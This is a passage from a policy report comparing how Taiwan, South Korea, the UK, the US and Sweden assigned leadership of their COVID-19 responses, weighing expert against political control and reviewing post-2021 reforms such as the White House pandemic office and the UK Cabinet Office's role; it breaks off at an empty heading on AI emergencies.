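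The vaccine shortage caused a much bigger political argument. The government said that China had obstructed a purchase from BioNTech, which China denied, and the opposition accused ministers of ordering too little too late. In July 2021 the chipmaker TSMC and a charity linked to Foxconn's founder agreed to buy ten million doses and donate them. The centre was also criticised for shortening quarantine for airline crews in April, shortly before the outbreak. Its commander was an obvious person to blame, having received credit for the closed border.

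In South Korea the complaints were more about privacy and money. Disclosure rules based on the lessons of MERS let strangers read where an infected person had eaten, shopped and spent the night. Legislators later restricted publication to necessary details, required officials to remove information that was no longer needed, and gave people a way to appeal. Restrictions on opening hurt small businesses, and the state eventually created a legal right to compensation. People who believed a vaccine had injured them often had trouble proving it. Shin and Ki cite a review that found South Korea had approved about 26 per cent of such claims and Japan 74 per cent. A special law widened compensation for vaccine injuries in 2025.

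### How much the structure explains

Taiwan and South Korea had both planned who would lead, but they also had several other advantages, so the planning may not be why they did well. Shin and Ki come close to crediting it when they say that the laws passed after MERS were the basis of South Korea's effective early response. However, they examined the laws rather than their effects, and the three experts who classified the laws had helped make them.

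Border control is the strongest rival explanation for Taiwan's few infections. The Taiwan CDC began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, three weeks before the command centre existed. From 7 February, Taiwan barred foreigners who had recently been in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, and required residents returning from the mainland to quarantine at home for 14 days, according to *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation*. Such controls can keep infections low on an island that has few to begin with, whoever is in command. South Korea is nearly an island too, since hardly anyone crosses its northern border, but enough infections got in to cause a large outbreak in Daegu, which the country had to control through testing and tracing.

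That required personal data and people willing to cooperate. Taiwan too linked travel histories to health insurance cards from 27 January, so doctors could see where patients had been. The public had also learned from the earlier epidemics. Taiwanese shoppers were emptying shelves of masks before anyone ordered them to wear one, and *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies* credits SARS with making people more alert and improving the government's plans. The same event thus produced both the structure and the compliant public, and two countries are too few to separate their effects well.

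Comparing each country with itself over time helps a little. South Korea had a plan and a disease agency in 2015 and still handled MERS badly, so having a plan is not enough. By 2020 the agency's authority had changed, but so had its data, staff and supply of tests. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development in South Korea* credits the experience of MERS with the country's quick development of test kits and its capacity of more than 20,000 tests a day. Taiwan had the same law, centre and commander in May 2021 as in 2020, but its results were much worse once the virus got past the border and there was little vaccine.

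The structure's effects are easier to see in particular tasks than in the number of deaths. Sixteen days after its first confirmed case, Taiwan had requisitioned the medical masks its factories made and begun selling them by insurance card, while the US was still allocating masks from its stockpile by population in April. But a planned lead was only part of the reason for this difference. South Korea also had a planned structure, yet it too ran short of masks and in March 2020 had to ration them to two per person a week. Its legislators added a ban on exporting medical supplies to the infectious disease law only after COVID-19 had arrived, whereas Taiwan's commander could requisition masks from the day he was appointed.

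## Scientific advisers, agency heads and elected leaders

Before the pandemic, Taiwan and South Korea had roughly decided the limits of their disease experts' authority. Where governments had not done so, scientists and politicians had to work out those limits during the pandemic, and people still disagree about which group should have been in charge.

### The case for experts

The argument for putting a scientist or an expert agency in charge has four premises, each open to a serious objection:

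- Experts understand the threat best. An epidemiologist who sees cases doubling every three days knows that there will be 128 times as many in three weeks if nothing changes. But experts disagree, and a pandemic calls for several kinds of them. Cairney and Toth, in *The politics of COVID-19 experts*, describe scientific advisers in Italy and the UK struggling with one another for visibility and influence. Somebody has to choose which experts to put in charge, and that choice is political.
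- They can act sooner, because nobody has to explain the problem to them first. On the other hand, scientists learn to wait for good evidence, which in a new outbreak may arrive after the best time to act.
- The public trusts them more than it trusts politicians. If so, the trust probably depends on their staying out of political arguments, and a scientist who closes schools is in the middle of one.
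- They do not have to win elections, so they can announce bad news. But voters can't remove them either, and their distance from elections is little help if a politician can silence them.

### The case for politicians

The opposing argument has three premises:

- Closing schools and restaurants trades health against education, income and liberty, and no fact about the virus can settle how much of one to give up for another. The best reply is that the conflict is sometimes smaller than it looks. As Hallett (2025) notes in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, lockdowns might shorten a pandemic and so reduce its total cost to the economy.
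- Only elected leaders can order other ministries to act. This is true in most countries, but it is a matter of law, and Taiwan's law gives such powers to an appointed commander.
- Politicians answer for the result. That works only if voters can tell who made the decision, and the next election may be years away.

The two sides disagree less about facts than about elections. One side thinks elections cause delay, while the other thinks they are the reason people should obey the government. The two sides also tend to focus on different questions. Scientists can estimate how much closing schools would slow the virus, but they have no special authority on whether that is worth a term of lost lessons. In an emergency, both questions usually come up in the same meeting, and someone has to answer them together.

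### The UK: scientists advised and ministers decided

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent members and meets only when there is an emergency. Sir Patrick Vallance convened it for COVID-19 on 22 January 2020 and chaired it with Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. It met 105 times over the next two years, and more than 350 scientists contributed. SAGE did not make policy or run any part of the response. Its advice reached ministers in stages:

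1. Officials sent SAGE questions. Most came from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat until May 2020, and from the Covid-19 Taskforce after that.
2. Specialist sub-groups worked on the answers. SPI-M-O compared the results of modelling teams from several universities, for example, and SPI-B studied how people were likely to behave.
3. SAGE discussed the evidence, and its secretariat wrote minutes setting out an agreed view, which Vallance and Whitty approved.
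4. The minutes went to departments. Vallance and Whitty also briefed Johnson in person and tried to convey the range of opinion behind the agreed view.

The scientists heard very little back from ministers. Vallance and Whitty did not tell SAGE what ministers had discussed, which helped to protect the scientists from political influence. But James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, said that its advice often seemed to "disappear into a black hole". The modeller John Edmunds said SPI-M-O did too little work on lockdowns in early March because he was not sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Modellers were therefore guessing what politicians would accept, even though ministers were saying publicly within weeks that they were following scientific advice.

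Some participants also disliked the agreed view. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, thought that leaving out minority opinions gave ministers too few options. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, replied that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which one to listen to and end up relying on one person. Hallett mostly agrees with Van-Tam. She thinks reaching agreement was worth the delay, which was two days at most by one estimate, but she wants future minutes to state how confident the group is.

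Ministers often had trouble understanding the science. Vallance wrote in his notes that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". Ministers also confused forecasts, which predict what will happen, with scenarios, which explore what would happen under certain assumptions. In autumn 2020 the government used worst-case scenarios to help justify the second lockdown to the public. Newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers when the scenarios did not come true. Ministers don't need to know how to build a model, but those who can't tell a scenario from a forecast are poorly placed to challenge or explain a model's results.

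### "Following the science"

Ministers used some version of this phrase at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett concludes that it blurred the line between advice and policy and obscured ministers' responsibility for their own decisions. It implied that science alone had determined the policy, though ministers also considered economic, social and practical matters. It also suggested that there was one settled scientific view. She thinks the phrase might have contributed to the abuse that some scientists received.

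Alex Thomas, the inquiry's expert witness, said politicians had used the phrase as a "shield" when decisions were unpopular. But Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, denied that it put too much responsibility on scientists, since politicians had considered the advice and then decided. That may well be what happened in the meetings, but the public could not see them. Johnson said he had recognised the limits of the phrase after a conversation with Whitty on 28 February, before most of those press conferences.

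For much of spring 2020, the public could not check what the scientific advice was. The government published the first SAGE papers on 20 March but no full set of minutes until 29 May. Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, to give its advice in public.

The UK had no equivalent of SAGE for economics, which weakens the argument that politicians should lead because they weigh health against income. The Treasury's chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, told the inquiry that there was no estimate of what a lockdown would cost in jobs or economic activity, or of the cost of not having one. In September 2020 a briefing paper for Sunak called a short "circuit breaker" lockdown "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but contained no analysis of what would happen to the economy without one. The Treasury defended the lack of estimates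 by saying that too much was unknown, especially how people would behave. That was a fair reason to give a wide range, but epidemiologists faced the same uncertainty about behaviour and still produced scenarios.

Hallett recommends publishing economic and social advice as well as scientific advice in future. In its response to her inquiry, the UK government says one of the problems was in turning scientific advice into coherent policy "in a transparent, methodical way".

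### The US: officials spoke with the White House's permission

On 25 February 2020 the CDC told Americans to expect the virus to spread in the United States and cause "significant disruption" to everyday life. Pence took charge of the response the next day. After the warning, the White House began requiring approval for all the agency's telebriefings, media requests and guidance documents, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The approvals caused long delays to health guidance and limited what the CDC could tell the public directly. Its regular telebriefings stopped in March.

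The CDC's warning was much more accurate than the administration's repeated message throughout February that the risk was low. Anne Schuchat of the CDC told the committee that senior officials had an "avoid bad news bias". She believed that people find even bad news reassuring if the government shares it, and become suspicious if it does not.

The White House had a reason to exert some control over public statements, since contradictory ones from different agencies would also have confused people. But it could have chosen one spokesperson without making the CDC wait for permission to issue guidance.

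The CDC's record gives reason to doubt that it would have led well. Its surveillance missed at least half the cases that entered the country in January and February, so officials wrongly assured the public that the virus was not spreading in the community. The agency also took weeks to find out what was wrong with its test kits. Two of the clearest early warnings came from other parts of the government. In late January the deputy national security adviser heard from Chinese scientists that the virus was spreading out of control, often through people without symptoms, and that the right comparison was the 1918 flu, not SARS. The White House passed this to Trump immediately. On 9 February a health official at the Department of Veterans Affairs warned colleagues that the United States was only a couple of weeks behind China.

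These warnings weaken the claim that the designated experts will see a threat first. But they add little to the case for political leadership, because the White House did not make a broad attempt to slow the spread until 16 March. Although CDC staff did not face voters, they had little distance from elections, because they worked in a department whose secretary the president appoints and Trump was seeking re-election that November.

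### Sweden: an agency led in practice

Sweden came closest to letting an expert agency lead. Its constitution bars the government and parliament from deciding how an administrative agency applies the law or rules in an individual case. The government also makes decisions collectively, so a single minister normally cannot give an agency orders. Several ministers cited this tradition when discussing their relationship with the Public Health Agency, which was responsible for coordinating disease control.

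The tradition restricted them less than this suggests. Sweden's COVID-19 Commission (2022), which the government appointed to examine the response, concluded that the government could exercise "quite far-reaching control" over its agencies. A bigger obstacle was the rule that each ministry keeps its normal responsibilities in a crisis, much like the UK's lead department model. The Public Health Agency reported to the health ministry, and the government's crisis secretariat, by then part of the justice ministry, could not get information directly from the agency.

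Until at least November 2020 the agency led disease control, and the government did not object. The agency at first wanted evidence before it recommended strict measures. Swedish law encouraged this by requiring such measures to rest on science and proven experience, which nobody had for a new virus. The limit on public gatherings did not fall to 50 people until 29 March. The agency's advice was also vague. For example, it told restaurant guests to keep "a sensible distance" from one another. The agency's director-general alone was ultimately responsible for balancing all the interests involved. The agency appointed an outside reference group on 17 April, after it had settled on its approach.

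The commission held the director-general responsible for measures that were too limited and too late, but it held the government ultimately responsible. Ministers had accepted the agency's assessments largely without criticism until late autumn and had never told it to change course. They published a "strategy" on 7 April that the government had not formally adopted. In July they asked the agency for three scenarios covering a whole year, but did not request regular analyses until late November.

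The same government moved much faster on the economy. On 11 March it announced the first of several emergency budgets. It set aside more than 300 billion kronor for the pandemic in 2020, only about half of which was needed. The commission praised this choice of speed over precision and wished the health authorities had done the same. The comparison is useful because the country and the weeks were the same and only the leadership differed, but it isn't entirely fair, since a government meets less resistance when it gives people money than when it closes their businesses.

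Sweden's death rate was at times among the highest in Europe in spring 2020, but its excess mortality over 2020 and 2021 was among the lowest, so the results do not make the agency look incompetent. The commission considered the reliance on voluntary measures fundamentally correct, agreed with keeping schools for younger children open, and doubted that long lockdowns were necessary. It mainly criticized the response in the first weeks, when speed mattered most and expert leadership was supposed to provide it.

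It also objected to the arrangement itself, because citizens can hold a government to account but not an agency. It proposed considering a central crisis body that would report to the government and could issue binding instructions to other authorities when there was no time to wait for ministers. The Public Health Agency would no longer be the government's only source of advice on fighting a pandemic.

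### Comparisons across countries

Two studies looked at many countries at once. Ladi, Panagiotatou and colleagues (2022), in *The role of experts and evidence-informed policies*, used official documents, academic work and press reports to compare 16 governments. Fourteen used expert bodies only for advice, while Russia and South Korea gave them executive powers. The researchers also sorted the countries by how much experts had influenced the response before vaccines arrived. Their figures for recorded deaths up to August 2022 give the following medians:

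| Experts' involvement | Countries | Deaths per million, lowest to highest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Australia, Germany, South Korea, Sweden | 509–1,892 | 1,144 |
| Medium | Greece, Kenya, Lebanon, Portugal, South Africa, UK, Zimbabwe | 107–3,095 | 1,898 |
| Low | Brazil, Bulgaria, India, Russia, US | 374–5,457 | 3,095 |

Median death rates were lower where leaders listened to experts, but the evidence is weak. Ladi and colleagues caution that the degree of expert involvement does not lead to straightforward conclusions about mortality. Poorer countries probably missed many deaths, which may explain India's low figure. The researchers also used public disagreements between experts and politicians to identify countries with low involvement, and these are more likely when a response is going badly. Giving experts executive powers made no obvious difference, since South Korea and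 Russia both did so but had 509 and 2,591 deaths per million respectively. The researchers also class Sweden's experts as advisers, although they were only advisers on paper.

Forster and Heinzel (2021), in *Reacting, fast and slow*, used regression analysis on 163 countries to test whether leaders with doctorates imposed their first compulsory restrictions sooner after the first case. The analysis controlled for wealth, democracy, quality of health care and the number of older people. Leaders with doctorates did act sooner in countries that the virus reached in the first two months. The difference disappeared around 11 March 2020, when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic and governments could copy one another.

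A doctorate is a rough measure of whether a leader listens to scientists, and countries that elect people with doctorates may differ in other ways. The finding is also about politicians who understood expert advice rather than experts who took over from politicians. Writing for LSE (2022), the same researchers argued that acting early on science may have saved thousands of lives but could not replace political debate about how to weigh personal freedom against public health.

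*From evidence to advice in France, Germany, and the UK* uses a third method, process tracing, which reconstructs events in detail to identify what caused them. The paper is therefore better suited to explaining how advice reached governments than to showing which system saved more lives.

### Which of the four jobs experts could do

| | UK | US | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding policy | Ministers, with advice from SAGE | The White House task force | The Public Health Agency in practice, then increasingly the government from November 2020 |
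| Coordinating departments | The Cabinet Office, after DHSC | Pence's office, later with FEMA | Ministries, through a group that could not make decisions |
| Running operations | DHSC and other bodies | HHS, then FEMA | Mainly 21 regions and 290 municipalities |
| Speaking to the public | No 10, with Whitty and Vallance | The White House, after the CDC's warning | Mainly the Public Health Agency |

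Experts did best when they spoke to the public about the disease itself. South Korea's disease agency did this throughout, and the CDC's warning in February was the most useful information any federal body gave Americans that month. Experts had more trouble when they appeared to be defending a policy. Dame Angela McLean, who later succeeded Vallance, pointed out that scientists stood beside ministers at British press conferences while nobody represented the other kinds of evidence. This made the decisions look more scientific than they were.

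Public health agencies have a mixed record of running operations, even within health. South Korea's agency ran testing and tracing well, but the US CDC could not produce a reliable test quickly, and Public Health England lacked the capacity to test and trace on a mass scale.

Health agencies were unable to coordinate departments in almost every country. Sweden's agency was supposed to coordinate disease control, but it could not make the regions start mass testing. The agency and the regions argued until the first wave was over about who was responsible and who would pay. Sweden's commission called this a "complete failure". The elected government had the authority to settle the argument, but it also let it continue.

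Politicians took over policy decisions once measures affected much more than health. This happened within days in Taiwan, while ministers in Britain had the final say from the start. In Sweden it happened only in late autumn, when the virus was already spreading widely again. The government then banned alcohol sales in restaurants and limited public gatherings to eight people without waiting for the Public Health Agency to ask.

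## How the US and the UK have redrawn lead roles since 2021

Like Sweden's commission, the US Congress and Hallett wanted a stronger centre of government after COVID-19. In December 2022 Congress created a permanent pandemic office in the White House, but the office had lost all its staff by the end of June 2025. In July 2024 Hallett proposed that the UK's Cabinet Office should lead preparations for the largest emergencies. The British government rejected the main part of her proposal, but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role and wrote plans for transferring the lead to it.

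### GAO's high-risk listing

On 27 January 2022 GAO added HHS's leadership and coordination of public health emergencies to its High-Risk List. The list covers federal programmes that are vulnerable to fraud, waste or mismanagement, or that need a complete overhaul (Christensen, *HHS is at ‘high-risk’ of failing to respond to future public health*, CNN). A listing carries no immediate penalty but signals to Congress that an agency needs special attention (Associated Press, 2022).

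GAO had more than a decade of audits behind the decision, covering hurricanes, Zika and Ebola as well as two pandemics. One of its directors, Denigan-Macauley (2023), in *Public Health Preparedness*, told a House subcommittee about five areas in which HHS kept falling short:

- Roles. HHS had not written clear roles for itself and its partners, or practised them. GAO's main example was the confusion over who was in charge of the Americans flown home from Wuhan.
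- Data. Since 2006 the law has required HHS to build a network of connected systems that would show outbreaks almost as they happen. GAO found little progress in 2010, in 2017 and again in 2022, when thousands of health departments and laboratories were still collecting data separately.
- Communication. In 2009 state officials said that HHS and DHS had overwhelmed them with information, some of it inconsistent. During COVID-19, HHS told its partners and the public little about its testing strategy.
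- Transparency. Federal guidelines on COVID-19 testing changed several times with little scientific explanation, which confused the doctors and health departments that had to apply them.
- Partners' capabilities. ASPR's officials thought its staff and supplies could support two simultaneous disasters in the continental United States for 30 days. Beyond that it would depend on other agencies, and GAO found that it did not fully understand what they could do.

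Only the finding on roles concerns who leads, while the others concern whether HHS could do the job. GAO sought to make HHS a better leader rather than replace it.

Progress has been slow. In April 2023 HHS had yet to carry out 91 (59 per cent) of GAO's 155 recommendations in this area. This is a crude measure, because publishing a testing strategy counts the same as building a national data network. The government as a whole was not doing much better a year later, when 220 (51 per cent) of GAO's 428 COVID-19 recommendations to all agencies were still open.

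GAO also keeps a shorter list of the recommendations it considers most important, and this list is harder to dismiss. In May 2024 it had 35 recommendations for HHS. According to GAO (2025), HHS carried out four of them over the next year, GAO added four more, and the list still covered emergency leadership. In August 2026, the website Legis1 still showed HHS on the High-Risk List.

Some of the original complaints have come up again. In GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2025), 19 experts on testing called for a national strategy with clear roles, more than five years after the CDC's first test kits failed. In 2026 GAO reviewed two programmes through which HHS gives out nearly $900 million a year for emergency preparation. States and local jurisdictions must write plans, train staff and hold exercises to get the money, but HHS was not collecting data on how prepared the states were, according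 to CIDRAP's *Nearly $900 million in HHS preparedness funds lack coordinated oversight, report says*.

### A promotion for ASPR

On 22 July 2022 HHS moved ASPR out of the health secretary's office and made it a separate agency within the department, alongside the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The initials now stand for Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response. HHS said the change would help ASPR mobilise a national response more effectively. The CDC announced its own reforms the following month.

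ASPR gained status, but the promotion probably did not make responsibilities clearer. The secretary must still choose between two agencies of equal rank, and in January 2026 HHS's agencies had yet to agree whether ASPR had any role in emergency repatriations. The 2022 mpox outbreak was an early test. Reporting on that response, GAO described "recurring challenges" and recommended a department-wide programme to identify and resolve them.

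HHS has the legal power to make agreements that give it operational control of other agencies' emergency medical assets, but it has never done so, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024). Officials told GAO that national guidance was enough and that no agency had ever refused to work with HHS. They instead used agreements for specific tasks, such as buying protective equipment through the Defense Department.

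HHS had reached almost the opposite conclusion after Crimson Contagion. Both conclusions may be true, since an agency can be willing to help and still not know who will assign it tasks.

### The White House pandemic office

In 2020 Trump chose who coordinated the federal response, first Azar and then Pence. Congress tried to make the job permanent with the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of a large spending bill and created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in the White House. The blog Daily Intake summarises the office's duties as advising the president and driving coordination and communication between agencies before and during an outbreak, so the law does not put the office in command of those agencies.

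Malone News' *Congress Builds a Safety Net (Part 2)* adds that the president appoints the director, and that the office must report to Congress every two years and produce a five-year outlook on preparedness. The newsletter is partisan, and its list of the office's achievements should be read with some care. It credits the office with a decision about splitting vaccine doses during the 2022 mpox response, but Congress did not create the office until that December. It also lists coordinating work on H5N1 bird flu and writing a playbook for biological incidents, which both fit the office's dates.

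The office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Congress never appropriated money for it because the government was running on temporary funding measures, so other agencies lent it staff and kept paying their salaries, as KVIA reported. A president who lost interest in the office could therefore let it empty without abolishing it, by not replacing people as they returned to their old jobs.

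Trump seemed at first to want to keep the office. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, he gave its director a seat on the National Security Council. But according to Think Global Health, everyone had left by the end of June, and the administration had not appointed a director, despite its legal duty to maintain the office. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House removed the staff.

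Sources disagree about who headed the office. NOTUS and Daily Intake describe Gerald Parker, a veterinarian with long government experience, as Trump's choice to lead it. Think Global Health says Parker was never appointed to that job and ran biosecurity and pandemic response at the National Security Council until he resigned in July 2025.

There was an argument for moving the work. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* points out that the National Security Council (NSC) already handled other kinds of biological defence, and that a separate pandemic office had divided the subject. But the same article says cuts to NSC staff left fewer officials to deal with biological events. Combining two teams also makes sense only if one of them remains, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the NSC's own health security unit had shut too.

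In 2026 the United States dealt with a record measles outbreak and a hantavirus outbreak linked to a cruise ship, while Ebola spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In early July the White House put Sara Brenner, a former FDA official on loan from HHS, in charge of the pandemic office. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, returned to the National Security Council as director of bioresponse. Former officials told NOTUS that both were well qualified but that two people could not do the work. One said agencies sometimes need somebody to "break the tie and say who's in charge".

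Most of these critics spoke anonymously, and some were defending an office where they had worked. But the staffing figures don't depend on their opinions, and at least one piece of work suffered. In 2025 Trump ordered new guidelines on research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days. More than a year later the White House had not released the guidelines, and a former official blamed staff turnover.

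### Who would lead an American pandemic response in late 2026

HHS would lead on health, as the law has long required. For the rest, according to a footnote in Denigan-Macauley's testimony, FEMA leads the overall federal response in emergencies and disasters. This is close to the split in roles that caused so much trouble in Crimson Contagion. It also depends on the president declaring an emergency or major disaster under the Stafford Act, because otherwise FEMA can only help whichever agency is in charge.

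If HHS and FEMA disagreed, the dispute would go to the White House. A spokesperson told NOTUS that three bodies there shared responsibility for pandemic preparedness: the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council. The mid-November 2026 version of KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists Marco Rubio as both national security adviser and secretary of state, and lists nobody as coordinator for global health security. It names Erica Schwartz as director of the CDC, Sean Kaufman as principal deputy at ASPR and Brenner as head of the pandemic office. On 30 November the administration made Brenner acting head of the FDA, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally, as temporary*. Unless she does both jobs, the pandemic office again needs a director.

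The recent outbreaks give some idea of who would speak to the public in a pandemic. Admiral Brian Christine, the assistant secretary for health, led a federal briefing on hantavirus in May 2026. He is a urologist, and SAN's *Official who led hantavirus briefing specializes in penile implant surgery, not infectious* reported that critics asked why an expert on infectious disease had not led it. His supporters said that the job called for communication and organisation. In a pandemic, the White House might well take over public communication, as it did in February 2020.

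The president would most likely choose a leader again in the first weeks of a pandemic. The law would not stop him, and a plan that puts HHS in charge of health and FEMA in charge of the rest still leaves the most important decisions to the White House. But a leader chosen in late 2026 would start with a much smaller staff than Pence, who inherited daily meetings of officials that the National Security Council had begun in mid-January 2020.

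### What Hallett proposed and what the government accepted

In her Module 1 report, Hallett recommended abolishing the lead government department model for whole-system emergencies. The Cabinet Office would instead lead preparations across all departments, monitor how well prepared they were, help them correct problems and report any left uncorrected to ministers. Her main reason was that a health ministry cannot settle disputes with the Home Office or the Treasury. She had also found that the UK was "ill prepared" in 2019, when many people at home and abroad thought it was among the best-prepared countries in the world, and a department that checks its own plans is unlikely to discover that kind of mistake.

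She also wanted a simpler structure, with one Cabinet-level committee in each of the UK's governments, chaired by its leader or deputy leader, and one group of senior officials below it.

The UK Government (2025) replied that January. It "broadly" agreed with her recommendations, but it kept the lead department model, which it said "retains an essential role". It gave several reasons:

- The department that deals with a subject every day understands it best. It also has the relationships and the means of getting things done.
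- Naming one department for each risk provides a clear line of accountability, from planning through to recovery.
- No single organisation can manage these risks alone, so the centre should support departments and help them share information.
- Resources are limited. The government therefore wanted the Cabinet Office to concentrate on the risks that its classified National Security Risk Assessment rates as catastrophic.

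For those catastrophic risks, the government accepted much of what Hallett had asked for. The Cabinet Office would drive preparations, help departments correct problems and take unresolved ones to a ministerial committee. The government also expects it to lead the response to a catastrophe, working closely with the lead department. DHSC would therefore still own the risk of a pandemic, but the Cabinet Office would supervise DHSC's preparations and probably take over the response.

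The new committee, the National Security Council (Resilience), dates from July 2024, the month of Hallett's report. The health secretary is a standing member, as Hallett had recommended. But the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, chairs it rather than the prime minister or deputy prime minister. The choice of chair matters because the case for a central lead rests on the prime minister's authority, and a committee can pass on that authority only if other ministers believe its chair has it.

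The government had also announced a review of national resilience in July 2024, and in July 2025 it published a Resilience Action Plan, which sets out its general approach and includes steps to better understand how risks affect vulnerable people. The government has kept the lead department model, and in written evidence to Parliament the Department of Health and Social Care describes itself as the lead department for preparing for, responding to and recovering from pandemics.

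### A plan for moving the lead

Johnson's government had to invent its committees and taskforce during the pandemic. The present government has written them down. The Cabinet Office updated its guide to managing crises, known as the Amber Book, in April 2025, and the UK government explained in March 2026, in its response to Hallett's Module 2 report, how a pandemic would now work:

1. COBR manages the opening phase.
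2. Ministers and officials then consider whether to move to a taskforce for the long haul. It would sit in the Cabinet Office, under an official appointed by the cabinet secretary, and would coordinate policy and data across departments.
3. The prime minister sets up Cabinet committees to go with it. The Amber Book recommends two, one for strategy and one for operations.
4. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland send liaison officers to the taskforce, and their ministers join meetings where appropriate.

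This follows Hallett's design closely. The government also accepted that arrangements should be ready in case a prime minister falls ill, as Johnson did in April 2020, and said the prime minister would make them. It was less willing to act on Northern Ireland, where Hallett had asked both governments to consider letting the first minister and deputy first minister jointly direct other ministers in an emergency. The UK government left any such change to the Northern Irish parties.

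In the UK, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) still has the larger share of pandemic preparation. It leads the implementation of the government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy and covers improvements in England up to 2030. The Cabinet Office has drafted a "concept of operations" for a pandemic, which describes the decision-making structures.

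For example, Pulse Today reports that if demand for protective equipment surges, DHSC and NHS England will allocate stock based on who faces the most risk, but only until the Cabinet Office's taskforce is in place. A similar provision could have settled in advance whether Azar still had a say over masks in March 2020.

The plans also partly address when the centre should take over. The plan for each catastrophic risk includes trigger points that warn when an emergency might become catastrophic. But the decision to move to a central lead "remains at the discretion of the Prime Minister", who considers how large, complex and severe the crisis is. There is also no fixed test for replacing COBR with a taskforce.

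### Exercise Pegasus

In September and October 2025, the UK government ran Exercise Pegasus, which it calls the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments, public agencies and the local forums that plan for emergencies. They spent several weeks responding to an imaginary pathogen.

The exercise tested communication with the public and "key elements" of a taskforce that included liaison officers from the devolved governments. The government used early findings in its strategy and promised a full report for winter 2026. It has said much more about who took part than about how well they performed. Those details matter because the most useful findings from Crimson Contagion were small ones, such as the rival briefings from HHS and FEMA.

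An exercise can show whether data reaches a taskforce and whether liaison officers know what to do. It is less likely to show whether a health secretary would admit that his department was failing, or whether a prime minister would act on a warning while case numbers were still low, because everyone taking part knows that the pandemic is coming.

### What is in place and what has been tried

Only one of these changes to the lead role, the American pandemic office, is specifically required by law. HHS reorganised ASPR by its own decision, and the British changes are government policy, which a later government could drop without asking Parliament. The UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* promises a draft All Pandemic Hazards Bill, so that ministers have legal options ready for different pathogens. It also promises that the UK Health Security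 Agency, which took over Test and Trace's work in 2021, will build new services for mass testing and contact tracing. A review of the UK's main emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act, is due by March 2027.

| Change | Status in late 2026 | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| White House pandemic office | Required by law since December 2022, without staff from mid-2025 to July 2026 | Bird flu under Biden, then the outbreaks of 2026 with one official |
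| ASPR as a separate agency | In place since July 2022 | Mpox, where GAO found recurring problems |
| Cabinet Office leadership in a catastrophe | Government policy, at the prime minister's discretion | Key elements of the taskforce tested in Exercise Pegasus |
| Strategy and operations committees | Recommended in the Amber Book since April 2025 | A similar pair ran from 2020 to 2022 |
| Cover for a prime minister who is ill | Accepted in March 2026, with arrangements to follow | Raab deputised in 2020 without guidance |
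| Mass testing and tracing by the UK Health Security Agency | Promised | None as a planned service |
| All Pandemic Hazards Bill | Promised in draft | None |

The legal basis mattered less than money and staff. Congress passed a law to make the White House office permanent but did not fund it, and the administration left the office empty for a year. No such law makes the Cabinet Office's emergency teams permanent, but their staff are civil servants who stay when the government changes, and the teams kept working through the change in July 2024.

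### Authority or knowledge

Hallett and the government agree that a central body has authority and a department has knowledge, but they disagree about which of these the lead body can more easily get from elsewhere. Hallett thinks the Cabinet Office can lead and draw on DHSC's experts, as the Covid-19 Taskforce drew on scientists and on data from other departments. The government thinks DHSC can keep the lead role and call on the Cabinet Office's authority when it needs to.

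Hallett's argument is stronger during a response. Experts can join a taskforce in days, and the British one was working within weeks, but a health secretary can't gain the power to overrule the chancellor.

The choice between DHSC and the Cabinet Office is less clear-cut for preparation, which was the subject of her recommendation. Preparing for a pandemic mostly means working on stockpiles, laboratories and hospital plans year after year. The people who can do this work are in DHSC, the UK Health Security Agency and the NHS. If the Cabinet Office took over, it would have to hire its own specialists or depend on people employed elsewhere. DHSC might also start to treat pandemics as another department's problem.

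The weak point in the government's approach is supervision. The government describes the Cabinet Office's role in monitoring other departments as "long-standing", so the role existed before 2020, when DHSC's preparations were seriously inadequate. Adding more monitoring to the same model will work only if it is a different kind of monitoring. The new ministerial committee and the annual national exercises may provide this, since the Cabinet Office can take complaints to the committee and support them with evidence from the exercises. It is unclear whether ministers will be willing to embarrass a colleague over a stockpile that is not yet needed.

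Having one body prepare and another respond is also risky. FEMA took the lead in March 2020 under a plan that had not given it that role. The Cabinet Office is better placed because it has helped write the pandemic plans and has practised parts of its role. But it would still be taking over a response that DHSC had mainly built, probably at the worst moment.

The British arrangement now broadly resembles South Korea's, except that in South Korea a red alert brought in the prime minister's headquarters, while in the UK the prime minister decides case by case. This discretion lets the UK avoid a full mobilisation for an outbreak that stays small. But all four UK governments underestimated the virus in early 2020, and a prime minister who underestimates a threat will probably also be late to decide that it needs a central lead.

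## Who would lead an AI emergency under present arrangements

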